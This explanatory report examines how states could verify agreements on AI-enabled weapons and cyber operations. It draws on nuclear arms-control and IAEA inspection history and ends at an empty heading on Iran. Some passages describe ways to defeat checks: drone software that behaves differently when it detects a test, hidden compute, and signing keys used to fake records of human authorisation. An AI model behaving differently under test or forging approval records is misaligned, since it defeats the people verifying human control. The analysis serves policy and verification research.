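# Verifying international agreements on AI-enabled military and cyber systems

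## What it means to verify an agreement on military and cyber AI

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that President Trump and President Xi had agreed, at a meeting in Shenzhen the day before, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, in China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention military decisions. Neither government announced a way to check the pledge. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen reported that neither had explained how the pledge would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

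States have made few promises to each other about military AI, and most of them include no means of verification. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes this channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces secrecy between rivals without verification or enforcement. Older arms-control treaties often went further. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, both provide for inspections. No comparable arrangement exists for AI in weapons or cyber operations, and researchers disagree about whether one is possible.

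### Four questions about one incident

Four terms matter from here on, and public argument often blurs them.

- Verification is judging, from evidence, whether a party is keeping an agreed rule.
- Monitoring is collecting the evidence on which that judgement rests, by sensors, records, inspections or intelligence.
- Attribution is establishing who carried out an operation and whether a state is answerable for it.
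- Arbitration is the binding settlement of a dispute by a third party whose authority both sides have accepted.

Official definitions of verification sometimes include monitoring. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, cites a UN expert panel that counts gathering and analysing information as part of verification, along with reaching "a judgement as to whether a party is complying with its obligations". Monitoring is worth distinguishing from verification because governments can judge the same evidence differently.

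To illustrate the difference, suppose states A and B have agreed that neither will let an AI system attack the other's electricity grid without a human officer's approval. One night, a third of the substations around A's capital switch off.

Engineers at the grid company recover the logs, which show that an intruder tried several thousand ways to get in within an hour, faster than any team of people could, and came through rented servers in a third country. A's intelligence agency adds some intercepted messages. All of this is monitoring, which is how A learns what happened.

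A's investigators must next attribute the intrusion by tracing the servers to the people who rented them and linking those people to a government. The intruder might be B's cyber command, a contractor paid by B, a criminal gang, or another state that wants A and B to fall out.

Even if A proves that B's cyber command carried out the attack, B may still have kept its promise about human approval. If an officer approved the attack, B has committed a hostile act and has probably broken other obligations, but not this one. To verify compliance, A needs to know what happened inside B's command centre, and A's grid logs don't record that.

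B either denies everything or insists that an officer signed off. If the two states agreed beforehand to accept a tribunal's ruling, the tribunal settles the dispute by arbitration. If they did not, each government decides for itself and the dispute continues.

A breach can also happen without any incident. If the rule had forbidden even building such a tool, B would have broken it when its engineers finished the work. Attribution would be easy because the tool would be in B's own building, and the only difficulty would be finding out that it was there.

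### What "AI-enabled" covers

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training sets the weights by running large amounts of data through the model. For the most capable models, this occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Training and most inference take place in data centres, which are buildings that hold many of these chips and need a lot of power and cooling, though a small model can run on a chip inside a drone.

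Militaries use these models in several different ways, and much of the work is in targeting and command software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes products from defence contractors that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains", the steps from spotting a target to striking it. JADC2, the US Defense Department's plan for joining up its command systems, relies on AI to sort incoming information for commanders, and one of its lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command and communications. A person using such systems may still make the decision, based on what the software displays.

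Once someone launches them, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. At the other extreme, Lonergan's list of military uses includes routine back-office work, which hardly anyone proposes to restrict.

Cyber operations are different again, because the tool need not be military. A general model that writes and reviews code well can look for flaws in software and write code that exploits them. A company runs such a model on its own products to repair them, but an intelligence service can run the same model on someone else's. In the remarks AsiaOne carried, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models already being used in cyberattacks.

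Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, liken AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and for that reason consider a ban on all military AI unworkable. Any real agreement would have to specify particular applications. It would also have to specify a stage, since their definition of arms control covers research, development, production, fielding and use. The stage greatly affects what evidence is available. A rule about training concerns a large industrial activity that runs for weeks in a building visible from space. The Shenzhen pledge concerns use, and the only evidence of whether an officer approved a strike may be a line in a military log.

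### The stages of a verification system

A full verification system usually has five stages: declaration, monitoring, inspection, a judgement of compliance and a response. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies each stage to AI in a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance every training run above a compute threshold (a set amount of calculation) and let the other monitor it.

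Others can check what they find against the declaration. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards, states declare their nuclear material, account for it and accept inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats a registry of AI chips as the nearest equivalent to this accounting.

For monitoring, Daley proposes that laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters keep records that would reveal any tampering. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories. States can also use national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and other remote collection), which need no help from the other side. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the SALT I, SALT II and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on such methods.

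If the records leave a doubt, Daley's secretariat would ask for managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets, such as covering equipment or keeping some rooms closed. Some treaties also allow a challenge inspection, which one party can demand at short notice at any site where it suspects a breach. For weapons, as opposed to training runs, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that inspectors examine only the parts of a system that AI must not control. In an armed drone, they would examine the software that releases the weapon, and the rest of the aircraft could stay off limits.

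In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) distinguishes two traditions of judging compliance that writers on AI tend to mix. In one, the International Atomic Energy Agency looks inside a state to determine whether its civilian nuclear programme is civilian. In the other, the parties to an arms-control treaty check each other, and each decides whether what it has observed fits the agreed limits. An agreement on military AI belongs mostly to the second tradition, and it is harder to verify in one respect because the thing to be examined is the military programme itself.

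The last stage is the response. Daley's two governments agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. Technical tools do not provide this response. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) states that the mechanisms it describes detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) analyses only the technical mechanisms of an agreement, which it distinguishes from the agreement's rules and from the institution that resolves disputes and penalises violations.

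Many agreements leave stages out. The bans on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines have no formal inspections, though they require members to be open about destroying their stocks. Lamberth and Scharre count both bans as successes. They attribute compliance with arms control mainly to reciprocity, the fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. Reciprocity depends on rivals finding out about violations.

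### The sceptical argument

Sceptics doubt that states will know. Their objections fit together into one argument with five premises:

1. Breaches look like permitted activity.
2. A state can keep a capability undeclared.
3. The access that would settle doubts exposes secrets.
4. Nobody can attribute an incident to the satisfaction of the accused.
5. No body is both trusted and empowered to judge.

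Two drones with identical hardware can differ only in a software setting that determines whether they wait for an officer's approval. Similarly, a model that finds flaws for a software company can also find them for an attacker. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear monitoring relies on physical measurements that independent experts can validate, and they see no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to infer a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but the methods are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Lamberth and Scharre add that the word "AI" is vague enough for two parties to disagree in good faith about whether a rule covers a given system.

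An inspector who could recognise a forbidden system on sight would still have to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that detecting hidden computing capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. They draw on figures from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings holding only 15 per cent of the world total. Epoch relied on public sources and was looking for large sites, so a government with spies and satellites would do better. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. A finished model is far easier to hide than the data centre that trained it, because its weights fit on a few disks.

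Inspections can confirm that a state is complying, but they can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off explains why arms control is rare, and both Daley and Lamberth and Scharre draw on their work. To confirm that officers approve strikes, an inspector would want to see the command software and its logs, but could also learn from them how that military chooses its targets and how fast it can act. An inspector with unrestricted access to a model could copy its weights. Daley argues that limiting what inspectors see leaves doubt about compliance, and that better analytical tools both help and hurt, because inspectors who can detect more breaches can also infer more secrets.

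The fourth premise is that waiting for a breach to do visible damage and then naming the culprit does not work as a substitute for inspections, at least when the accused government contests the accusation. Intruders route their operations through other people's computers. The best evidence against them often comes from intelligence that the accuser will not publish for fear of losing the source, so the accused can call the charge unproven. AI may make this worse, because if the intruder was a widely available model, investigators may be able to identify the model from the traces it left but learn very little about who was running it.

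The two sides then have rival accounts and, according to the fifth premise, nobody to decide between them. A third party's ruling binds a state only if the state has consented to that party's authority. The United States, China and Russia can each veto action in the UN Security Council. The other great powers would not trust an institution that one of them dominated, but an institution that none dominated might be unable to make them comply. The mood at Shenzhen was also unpromising. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were always political, and they expect the same of AI.

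Sceptics conclude from these premises that states cannot verify an agreement on military AI or AI-enabled cyber operations, and that a prudent government should plan as though its rivals will break one. Some would call such an agreement harmful, because the side that complies gives up something the other may secretly keep. Lamberth and Scharre supply part of this argument, but they think arms control may be feasible for some military uses of AI.

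The argument holds only if the other party has no way to get evidence. If inspectors could work without taking secrets away with them, for example, it would matter much less that a satellite cannot tell one drone from another. The lack of a judge is a separate problem, because two governments could have excellent evidence and still have no agreed way to settle what it proves. A state could also respond to evidence it finds convincing without waiting for a ruling.

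## Telling a forbidden AI system from a permitted one

An agreement on military AI could forbid states from developing, possessing, deploying or using a system. Each kind of breach leaves evidence in a different place.

- Development includes research, building and testing, so the evidence is in laboratories, on test ranges and, for a large model, in the data centre that trains it.
- Under a ban on possession, the finished item is itself the breach. One missile in a shed would prove it, and so would one copy of a file.
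- A ban on deployment lets a state own the item but not field it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit in this way, without restricting the weapons or the rockets on the ground. For AI, the evidence would be on the computers that military units actually run.
- Use is an event, and most of its evidence is usually with the victim.

Negotiators often combine bans on use with bans on possession. A UN Group of Governmental Experts has spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Its *Rolling text* (2025) prohibits some uses outright. It also requires states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, except for the few they need for training and for developing countermeasures. Because of this exception, an inspector who found such a weapon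 in storage would still have to establish why it was there.

The case for banning uses rather than tools is clearest in cyber operations. *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons* (Roguski, 2021) divides a cyber weapon into a way of reaching the target computer, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in it) and a payload that does the damage. Ways of reaching the target vary widely. Stuxnet reached Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz on an employee's USB stick, while the SolarWinds attackers hid their code in a software company's routine updates. Police and intelligence services also rely on exploits, and governments don't want to give them up. One White House official called immediate disclosure of software flaws "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". Even states with a policy of reporting flaws to the manufacturer report only about 90 per cent of those they find.

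Inspecting a cyber weapon would also stop it from working, because once another state has read the code, it can repair the flaw the weapon exploits on its own computers. Roguski argues that because code is so easy to copy and move, inspectors would need access to a government's entire network, which no state would accept.

A ban on use needs none of this. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their manufacture. The drawback is that a state may build and store whatever it likes, and if it attacks, the victim must prove who did it. A use ban also works badly when the forbidden act looks the same from outside as a permitted one. A grid's own logs can show a breach of "do not attack power grids", but they can't show whether an officer approved the attack, as in the example of states A and B.

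### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two scales to explain why some tools are much easier to police than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Rules on military AI often have to separate one military use from another, so distinguishability here has the slightly wider meaning of how easily an observer can tell a forbidden item or activity from a permitted one.

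Four things make a technology's permitted and forbidden uses distinguishable: physical properties, separate paths of development, visible patterns of deployment, and slow conversion from one use to the other. Inspectors have to see more when the uses are hard to distinguish, and they learn more than verification requires when the technology is highly integrated. For example, an inspector looking for armed drones in a civilian factory also sees how the country could make every other kind of drone in wartime.

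Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies on both scales and compared the ratings with the record of arms control. They call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone", because it is where states most need intrusive inspections and where accepting them is riskiest.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1944–1970 | Low | Low | Talks on a freeze failed in 1964 |
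| Long-range rockets, 1970–2020 | High | Low | SALT, START and New START |
| Biotechnology, 1953–2020 | Low | High | A ban with major verification problems |
| Drones, 2006–2020 | Low | High | No agreement |
| Cyber weapons, 1969–2020 | Low | High | No agreement |
| General AI models | Low | High | No agreement |

The last row extends their method, since their data set covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. A general AI model does badly on almost every count. Its weights have no physical size or shape to recognise. Companies and armies train models on the same kinds of chips with much the same methods, and converting a model to military work may require only new instructions. Deployment could differ if armed forces ran their models on separate networks, but outsiders can't see into those networks. Integration is high because the same model can work in a targeting cell and a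 payroll office, and an extra copy costs almost nothing.

But a rating can change, as the two rows for rockets show. In 1964 the United States knew where the main Soviet space facilities were, but the Soviet Union launched satellites and nuclear missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. The United States asked for inspections to tell the two apart, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch pads, while the missiles had moved into underground silos. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Engineers and generals had made these changes for their own reasons, but states that wanted an agreement on AI could deliberately build permitted systems to look different from forbidden ones.

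Peaceful and hostile space technology, by contrast, was hard to tell apart. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with one to sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. Mistrust alone doesn't explain the failure, because the last round, from 1987 to 1989, overlapped with the treaty under which the same two governments opened their missile bases to each other's inspectors.

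The dead zone is a tendency, and Vaynman and Volpe stress that many other factors affect arms control. It also contains one agreement, the ban on biological weapons, so it mainly lacks agreements that anyone can verify. An AI system may fall outside the dead zone if its job is narrow enough. AI in nuclear command is hard to see but has a niche role. Civilian nuclear plants have the same combination, and states accepted intrusive inspections of them. The American plan to connect nuclear command to other command systems would make AI's role there less isolated.

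### How inspectors told one missile from another

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2018). The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres.

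The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. In the field, the SS-25 sat on its launcher in a sealed canister, and American negotiators feared that a canister might hide an SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that a detector outside the canister could tell the two missiles apart by their patterns of fast neutrons, which differed because the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one.

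In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both types at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. At later inspections the team measured each canister, and the missile passed if the readings were within 50 per cent of the benchmark. Otherwise the hosts had to open the canister. The team could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

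The detector responded to warheads, not to the missile, so a crew could in principle have fooled it by putting a single warhead on an SS-20, but the random opening meant they would have risked being caught. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, notes that no other verification provision in the treaty dealt with the weapons' nuclear components.

During the treaty's first three years, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year, each with up to ten inspectors and lasting no more than 24 hours. Both sides made all 60. By the end of May 1991, they had eliminated every missile they had declared.

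Inspectors also watched factory gates. Americans lived beside the plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, which had assembled the SS-20 and now assembled the SS-25. Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Both teams checked outgoing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and did not need access to the factory floor. Gate monitoring shows only what leaves that plant, but a country has few plants that can build such missiles.

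Treaties on longer-range missiles gradually began to count things that were harder to see. The SALT agreements counted launchers because, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains, counting warheads required on-site inspections that Moscow would not allow. START, signed in 1991, counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads. Its inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, let inspectors confirm a missile's type by looking at and measuring it.

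New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The total included the warheads actually on each missile, but each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, and notified each other when one moved or changed status. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their shape. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

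Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The detectors and counting rules had not failed. They let inspectors tell the items apart, which made verification possible, but both governments also had to be willing to continue it.

Counting missiles worked because they were large, expensive and few, and changed so slowly that an inspector's measurements stayed valid. Two sides that barely trusted each other could take a measurement together and agree on the result. Missiles had few other uses, so inspecting a missile base revealed little about the rest of the army. AI software has almost none of these advantages, although some of the machines that carry it do.

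### Three hard cases

Suppose a state promises not to field drones that choose their own targets. It owns a thousand drones of one model, and half have a software mode that lets them do this. All of them have the same camera, radio, explosive and chip, so an inspector can't tell by looking which ones have the mode. A test flight shows only what the drone does with its current settings, and software can behave differently when it detects a test. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to malware that stays inactive until it reaches a real target. An inspector who reads the code can find the mode, but the owner can reinstall it the next morning.

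The UN experts' definition makes the case even harder because it covers any weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. Read strictly, the definition includes a drone whose autonomous mode is switched off. A looser reading might also include any drone that needs only an update to gain that mode.

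War would produce better evidence. If drones keep finding moving targets after jamming has cut their radio links, they may be selecting the targets themselves, although a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also keep working. A captured drone may still have its software in memory. However, this evidence would come after the drones were deployed, and it would come from the deploying side's enemy.

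The second case is a flaw-finding model that works equally well for a company making repairs and an intelligence service planning attacks. Both could use the same model, the same chips and mostly the same instructions, and for much of the work they share the aim of finding every flaw. They differ in what they do with the flaws they find. An outsider can see the flaws that a state reports but not the ones it withholds, and a list of the withheld flaws would let anyone who read it repair them. Because the same model can serve both uses, a ban on possessing such models would also take them away from defenders. Roguski instead suggests rules on disclosing flaws. These would reduce the stock of usable exploits, but nobody could confirm that a state had disclosed every flaw it knew about.

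The Shenzhen pledge poses a different difficulty because its content is unclear. In remarks carried by AsiaOne, Bessent said in a single sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

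Suppose an officer orders an offensive and a swarm of drones then picks several hundred targets on its own. The state has broken its promise several hundred times under the "any" wording, but has kept it under the last wording, because a human was involved in the launch. Until the two governments settle what they promised, an inspector could not determine whether the state complied, even with perfect records of the whole operation. "Involved" is also vague. It could describe an officer who studies each target for ten minutes or one who approves a list of 200 without reading it. An inspector could check whether an officer was present, what the screen displayed and how long the officer took, but only inside the command post or in its logs.

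### Making human control checkable

Several proposals try to give inspectors something to measure. The most detailed, *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), is the source of CSET's idea of inspecting only the parts of a weapon that AI must not control. It divides a weapon's software and hardware into open "verification zones" and closed "quarantine zones", which inspectors assume may contain AI.

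The inspector of an armed drone traces where the weapon-release system gets its commands. The drone passes if those commands can come only from an open zone that contains no AI, and fails if any can come from a closed zone. A short program between the zones, which Mittelsteadt calls a checkpoint, blocks all but permitted messages. It could, for example, let a navigation AI send coordinates but not the order to fire. The inspector then needs to understand only the checkpoint and the release system, not the rest of the drone's code.

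Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide this way, that the checkpoint might slow them down, and that opening part of the software creates a cybersecurity risk. The checkpoint can show that the order to fire came through a human channel, but not that the person understood what the AI had recommended.

He also proposes a simpler first check, which is to look for specialised AI chips in the weapon-release system. If the system has no such chips and no connection to a system that has them, AI probably does not control it. This check suits large, fast systems that need such chips. Small drones, where the problem is worst, can run AI on ordinary processors, so a missing AI chip proves little about them.

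Neither check remains reliable after the inspectors leave, because the owner can then change the software. Mittelsteadt proposes using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the code. Changing even one line produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the code. Inspectors could therefore keep the hash, recalculate it on their next visit and see whether anything had changed. A device on the weapon could also recalculate the hash continuously and transmit the result.

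However, a routine software fix changes the hash just as a forbidden mode does, so each update would need a new inspection, and armies at war may update their drones constantly. The inspectors must also be sure that the device reads the code the drone is running and not a clean copy kept to show them. Mittelsteadt also suggests monitoring the faint radiation that electronics emit as they run code, and treating unexpected changes as a warning. This is the closest mechanism in his report to the neutron detector, but he says that all his mechanisms need more research before anyone can judge whether they are viable.

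Hashes could also protect a record of human commands. Each time an officer authorised a strike, the system would log the order, the time and the officer's digital signature. It would send a hash of the entry to the other state or a neutral body, but keep the entry itself secret. After a disputed strike, the accused state could disclose that entry, and the hash would show that nobody had changed it since. Such a record would provide evidence of whether a human had authorised the strike, which the victim's own logs cannot. But software holding the officer's signing key could produce an entry with a valid signature without the officer's involvement, and even a genuine entry would show only that someone approved the strike, not how carefully. The accused state would also have to be willing to disclose the entry.

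Another approach is to restrict features that outsiders can see instead of the software. Lamberth and Scharre include limits on the physical characteristics of AI-enabled systems among their options. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 similarly limited the tonnage of warships. A treaty could limit the size, range or payload of uncrewed armed vehicles, whether a person or software controls them, and states could check much of this with their own satellites. But it would also restrict remotely piloted vehicles, which most armed forces want to keep. This approach is more promising for large aircraft and ships than for drones that fit in a car boot.

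### Where the UN talks stand

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. The December 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists measures such as limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. An investigator could compare some of these limits with what happened on the battlefield, but the draft does not provide for anyone outside the state to do so. It requires each state to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the laws of war.

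The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed requirements for traceability and predictability in the July 2026 draft. But the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticised the lack of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the removal of a rule that would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Its reasons were humanitarian. For example, a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon. The rule would also have helped with verification, because the wreckage of a target would often show whether the attacker had complied.

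The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In October, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed negotiating a draft protocol and finishing by 2028. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution the following week, and took the vote as a sign of broad support for controls on AI weapons.

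The Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but a mandate required consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding.

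## How nuclear inspectors look for undeclared activity

New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile because its owner had declared the base where it was kept. To find missiles at undeclared bases, Washington and Moscow relied mostly on their satellites and spies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not make them, has to verify both the correctness of a state's declaration (whether what the state declared is true) and its completeness (whether the state declared everything).

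It is harder to check that a state's declaration is complete than that it is correct. To check correctness, inspectors go to the listed places and measure what is there. A hidden plant could be anywhere in the country, and inspectors who find nothing can't tell whether nothing is hidden or they looked in the wrong places. The sceptics' second premise, that a state can keep a capability undeclared, concerns completeness, and nuclear inspectors have more experience with this problem than anyone else.

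### Checking what a state has declared

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept comprehensive safeguards. Each of these states reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds, in what form and where, and sends the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility. Inspectors check the building against the drawings for differences, such as a pipe that the drawings don't show.

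Each facility keeps accounts of its material, much as a bank does with money. About once a year the operator measures everything in stock, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and other removals − closing stock

With perfect instruments and no theft, the amount of nuclear material measured would match the amount on record. Inspectors check the operator's figures by counting containers, measuring the radiation from some of them and sending small samples to a laboratory. Between visits they use seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that somebody opened the container, though a seal can't keep anyone out. If the seal is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again.

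The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a state might cheat, such as borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or falsifying shipping records. Inspectors can respond by visiting both plants at once, measuring the radiation from the fuel, and comparing the sender's records with the receiver's. It is harder to catch a state that takes small amounts, because the loss can pass as measurement error.

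The agency decides how large a loss matters by using the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for material lost in manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235.

Inspectors also have to detect a loss before the missing material can be made into a weapon. The glossary estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The agency's traditional goal is to detect an abrupt loss within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. A state that diverted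 plutonium metal could therefore finish the components before the one-month deadline for detecting the loss.

Measurement error makes the quantity goal hard to meet at a large plant. Japan planned for its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. At a plant of that size, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent would amount to 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

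If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, measurement error alone would produce a shortfall above 8 kg in about 46 per cent of years, so an agency that treated every such shortfall as suspicious would often accuse honest operators. To limit false alarms to one year in twenty, it would have to set the alarm threshold at about 132 kg. A state would then have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching it. For inspectors to have the same chance of catching a loss of 8 kg, the plant would have to cut its measurement uncertainty to about 0.03 per cent.

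More frequent accounting makes a large, sudden theft stand out, because one per cent of a month's plutonium is less than 7 kg. But a state that took 700 grams a month would still have a significant quantity within a year, and no single month's accounts would look odd. Inspectors at such plants therefore also depend on cameras, seals and their own instruments. Even so, checking a plant whose location is known is easier than finding an undeclared one.

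### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the NPT and accepted safeguards. During the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, measured the declared reactor fuel, and found no sign that any was missing.

The ceasefire terms after the 1991 Gulf War gave UN inspectors far wider access, and within months they uncovered a weapons programme that employed thousands of people. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in several ways. One used huge electromagnets, a method American scientists had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the safeguards inspectors had not entered because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

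Comprehensive safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state has declared it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could in theory request a special inspection anywhere. In practice, its routine inspections were limited to what the state had declared, and it had little information to justify going elsewhere. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which drove policymakers to greatly strengthen the system.

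They first changed the rule on new plants. States had been sending preliminary designs 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but a 1992 change called modified Code 3.1 required them to send these as soon as they decided to build. In 1993 the agency started a wider programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the programme's measures needed new legal powers, which were set out in a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol. The agency's board approved its model text in May 1997.

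The protocol requires states to declare more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. A state that wants a secret enrichment plant must then also hide the plant's suppliers or explain where their output went.

Inspectors also gain complementary access, the right to visit such places, usually at 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice. They may take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. Work with uranium scatters particles too small to see, and some stay in dust and cracks for years. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle. If a state says it has never enriched uranium above 5 per cent, it would need to explain a particle enriched to 60 per cent.

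Even with these powers, inspectors need some idea of where to look, and Baker notes that they rely partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. The IAEA's most favourable finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. The IAEA draws this conclusion after evaluating all its information and finding no indication of diversion or undeclared work, so the conclusion's reliability depends on how well it searched.

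### North Korea, 1992–94

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and the next month it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear centre. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in several batches over about three years. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that should have come from the same fuel.

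North Korea had therefore probably made more plutonium than it had declared, though the samples could not show how much. American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like disguised waste stores, and waste from them might have revealed the amount. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT.

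The agency's board found North Korea in breach and reported the case to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors select and set aside the rods that would have revealed the reactor's history. That October it froze the reactor under a deal with the United States that postponed the questions about past activity. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

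Within months of North Korea's declaration, a few samples showed that it was false. But the country could still refuse the inspection that would have measured the discrepancy, and then destroy much of the remaining evidence.

### Iran since 2015

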